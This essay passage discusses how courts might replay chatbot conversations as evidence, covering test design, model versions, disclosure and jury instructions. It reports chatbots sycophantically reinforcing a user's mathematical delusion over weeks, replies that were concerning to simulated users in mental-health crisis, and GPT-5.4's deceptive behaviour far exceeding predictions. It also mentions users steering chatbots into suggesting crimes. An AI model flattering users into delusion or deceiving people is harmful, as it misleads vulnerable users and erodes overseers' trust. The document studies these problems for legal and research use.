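Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a test of this kind for lawsuits against AI companies. The tester keeps the facts the same and varies only what the user seems to want, over many trials and whole conversations. The tester also changes a fact that should matter, to check that the model responds to the change. In the agent's case, the tester might make her sound bitter about the agency in one version and state in another that her contract lets her keep her clients.

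Suppose the suggestion appears in 134 of 200 replies to her original message and in 130 of 200 replies to a neutral one. Almost any agent who asked would probably have seen it, so we can't infer anything about her from its appearance. If it appeared in only 4 of the replies to the neutral message, something she wrote prompted it, and the expert should find out what. In either case, the counts don't show whether she adopted the suggestion.

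Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used replays to study chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They had an AI model play users with mental health problems and identified the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply in each conversation. They then regenerated that reply twice, once after the original user message and once after a calmer version. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. In a second test, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, and the chatbot's later replies were somewhat safer for at least five turns.

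An expert in a court case should compare replies to the calmer message with fresh replies to the original message, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, and not with the concerning reply itself. A lawyer picks a reply from a log because it is unusually bad, so a second attempt will often look better even if the message is the same.

The New York Times tried a replay with a real log, in an article that DT Next carried as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, and it had convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Reporters gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had them write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started.

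Brooks had earlier described his discovery to Gemini in a new chat, and Gemini estimated the chance that it was real at close to zero. This suggests that the conversation's history contributed strongly to the agreement. But the reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, from a log of more than 5,000 exchanges.

A chatbot's response can depend heavily on how much of the conversation it has seen. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models none, part or all of the same 116-turn delusional conversation, in which a researcher had played the user. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Replaying only the last few turns could therefore make a chatbot look safer or less safe than it was.

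### What a replay can't recreate

Chatbots' replies vary from run to run, so a few replays prove little. If a chatbot makes a suggestion 10 percent of the time, there is about a one in eight chance that the suggestion won't appear in any of 20 runs.

The expert also needs the right version of the model. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which they distinguish from the highly sycophantic 2025 version. If an expert used the 2024 model to replay a chat from late April 2025, the chatbot might seem much less agreeable than the one the user had. Companies also make small updates without announcing them. Judges already order companies to preserve chats and could order them to preserve the model too, but the order would have to come before the company retires the model. Replays may be easier when the user ran a model on his own computer, since the exact file may still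 be on the disk.

Outside experts usually access a commercial model through its developer interface, which can differ from the app. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that their tests left out any system prompts, extra safety software and memory of the user that the apps might have. Any of these could have produced the disputed suggestion.

Even a model's developer can struggle to reproduce its behavior. OpenAI predicts how often a new model will misbehave after release by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing a reply and having the new model write a replacement (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

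Some predictions were much worse. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one kind of deceptive behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the true figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own earlier conversations. The model still behaved differently than it had in real use, and this difference explained most of the largest errors.

OpenAI measured rare behavior, and common advice should be easier to reproduce. But OpenAI also averaged over a huge number of conversations, while a court cares about one. A replay is probably good enough to distinguish advice that almost everyone gets from advice that almost nobody gets, but it shouldn't be used to claim that the chance was 65 percent rather than 50.

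The user is even harder to replay. Nobody knows what the agent would have typed next if the chatbot had never mentioned the client list. Researchers could have an AI model play her, but *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that fully simulated participants produced conversations unlike those of real people. The study instead replayed single messages from real participants.

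There seems to be no reported trial in which a party replayed a defendant's own chats for a jury.

### Whole conversations, experts and instructions

A party who quotes a chat should have to hand over the whole conversation in its original data format, including both the user's and the AI's messages. The opposing party could then check who introduced an idea. This would take little effort, because whoever chose the quotation normally has the rest.

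Handing over everything the user ever typed is harder to justify. TechSpot reports that defense lawyers in one lawsuit over social media addiction obtained a teenager's ChatGPT history, including his question about his father's comment on a possible settlement. A lawyer quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck points out that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist or a parent. Some judges have set limits. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for one litigant's chats because they were part of a protected litigation strategy (Dippenaar, 2026, *Your ChatGPT prompts could become evidence one day*). A reasonable compromise would be to have a neutral examiner search the other chats for earlier mentions of the disputed idea and disclose only those.

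Expert evidence is useful if it concerns the model the person used and the expert discloses every test. A defense lawyer who shows three replays in which the chatbot suggested the crime may have run 300 in total. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, Cox (2026) discusses a "numerator/denominator problem" with AI testing in a copyright case against Anthropic.

Lawyers may be able to keep their failed tests secret. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court held that the law can protect prompts lawyers write for a lawsuit as their legal thinking, according to Inside Class Actions (2026). But in May 2026 another federal court held that the other side could examine how an expert witness had used AI to narrow down documents, because this was part of her method (Greenberg Traurig, *The New Litigation Metadata*). It would therefore be better for the testifying expert to run the replays than for the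 lawyer to run them first and pass on the best ones.

Experts can be unreliable too. In the case against Anthropic, both sides submitted expert declarations in a dispute over how many prompts and replies to produce. One of Anthropic's declarations cited an article that didn't exist, which the company's lawyers called an honest mistake, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025).

A party might also offer the replay results without an expert witness, which the proposed Rule 707 is meant to discourage. Even without that rule, judges should be reluctant to admit the results on their own, because jurors need someone to explain which model produced them and how it was set up.

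A jury instruction would be the easiest of these measures to adopt. A judge could tell jurors that the chatbot's words are not the defendant's, that they may use those words to understand what the defendant read and answered, and that agreeing with a suggestion is not the same as intending to carry it out. The judge should add that a person can adopt someone else's idea and be fully responsible for it.

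Such an instruction would do no harm, but it might not help much. Mock jurors still tend to convict on confessions that they know police coerced, so a warning probably won't erase the impression left by a vivid transcript. Showing the user's and the chatbot's words in separate columns might help more. Researchers could test both approaches with mock juries.

### "The chatbot led me"

A skeptical prosecutor might say that none of this is necessary, because jurors have always interpreted ambiguous remarks and know that "yeah, sure" can mean very little. According to ABC 17 News, legal experts told CNN that courts treat chatbot conversations much like Google searches, which can also reveal a person's motive and state of mind.

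This is right about many logs. Nobody needs Bayes' rule to interpret Ryan Schaefer's messages to ChatGPT, in which he said that he had smashed car windows and asked whether he would go to jail. But everyday experience is a poorer guide to long conversations with a chatbot. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, or at least 11 for each of his. Few jurors know anyone who talks that much, agrees that readily and can draft a plan in seconds. *Chat GPT prompts* (2025), a post on the British family-law blog Pink Tape, takes a sensible middle position. It acknowledges that prompts differ from searches and that their meaning depends heavily on the facts, but predicts that they will be important evidence in some cases.

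A chat log often shows whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a plan. Prosecutors may worry that any defendant can claim the chatbot gave him the idea, but the log makes this excuse easier to check than most. If a man says that a friend suggested a burglary, there may be no record of the conversation. The log also helps prosecutors when it shows that the user raised the plan himself or kept going after the chatbot objected.

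A user could get a chatbot to propose a crime so that he could blame the chatbot later. He might ask leading questions or regenerate the reply until he got the one he wanted. The full chat data may show this, and replaying the chat may show that the model rarely suggests such a crime unless the user steers it there. If he has deleted the chat and no copy survives, jurors will have to judge his story by how well it fits the rest of the evidence, as they would any other defendant's.
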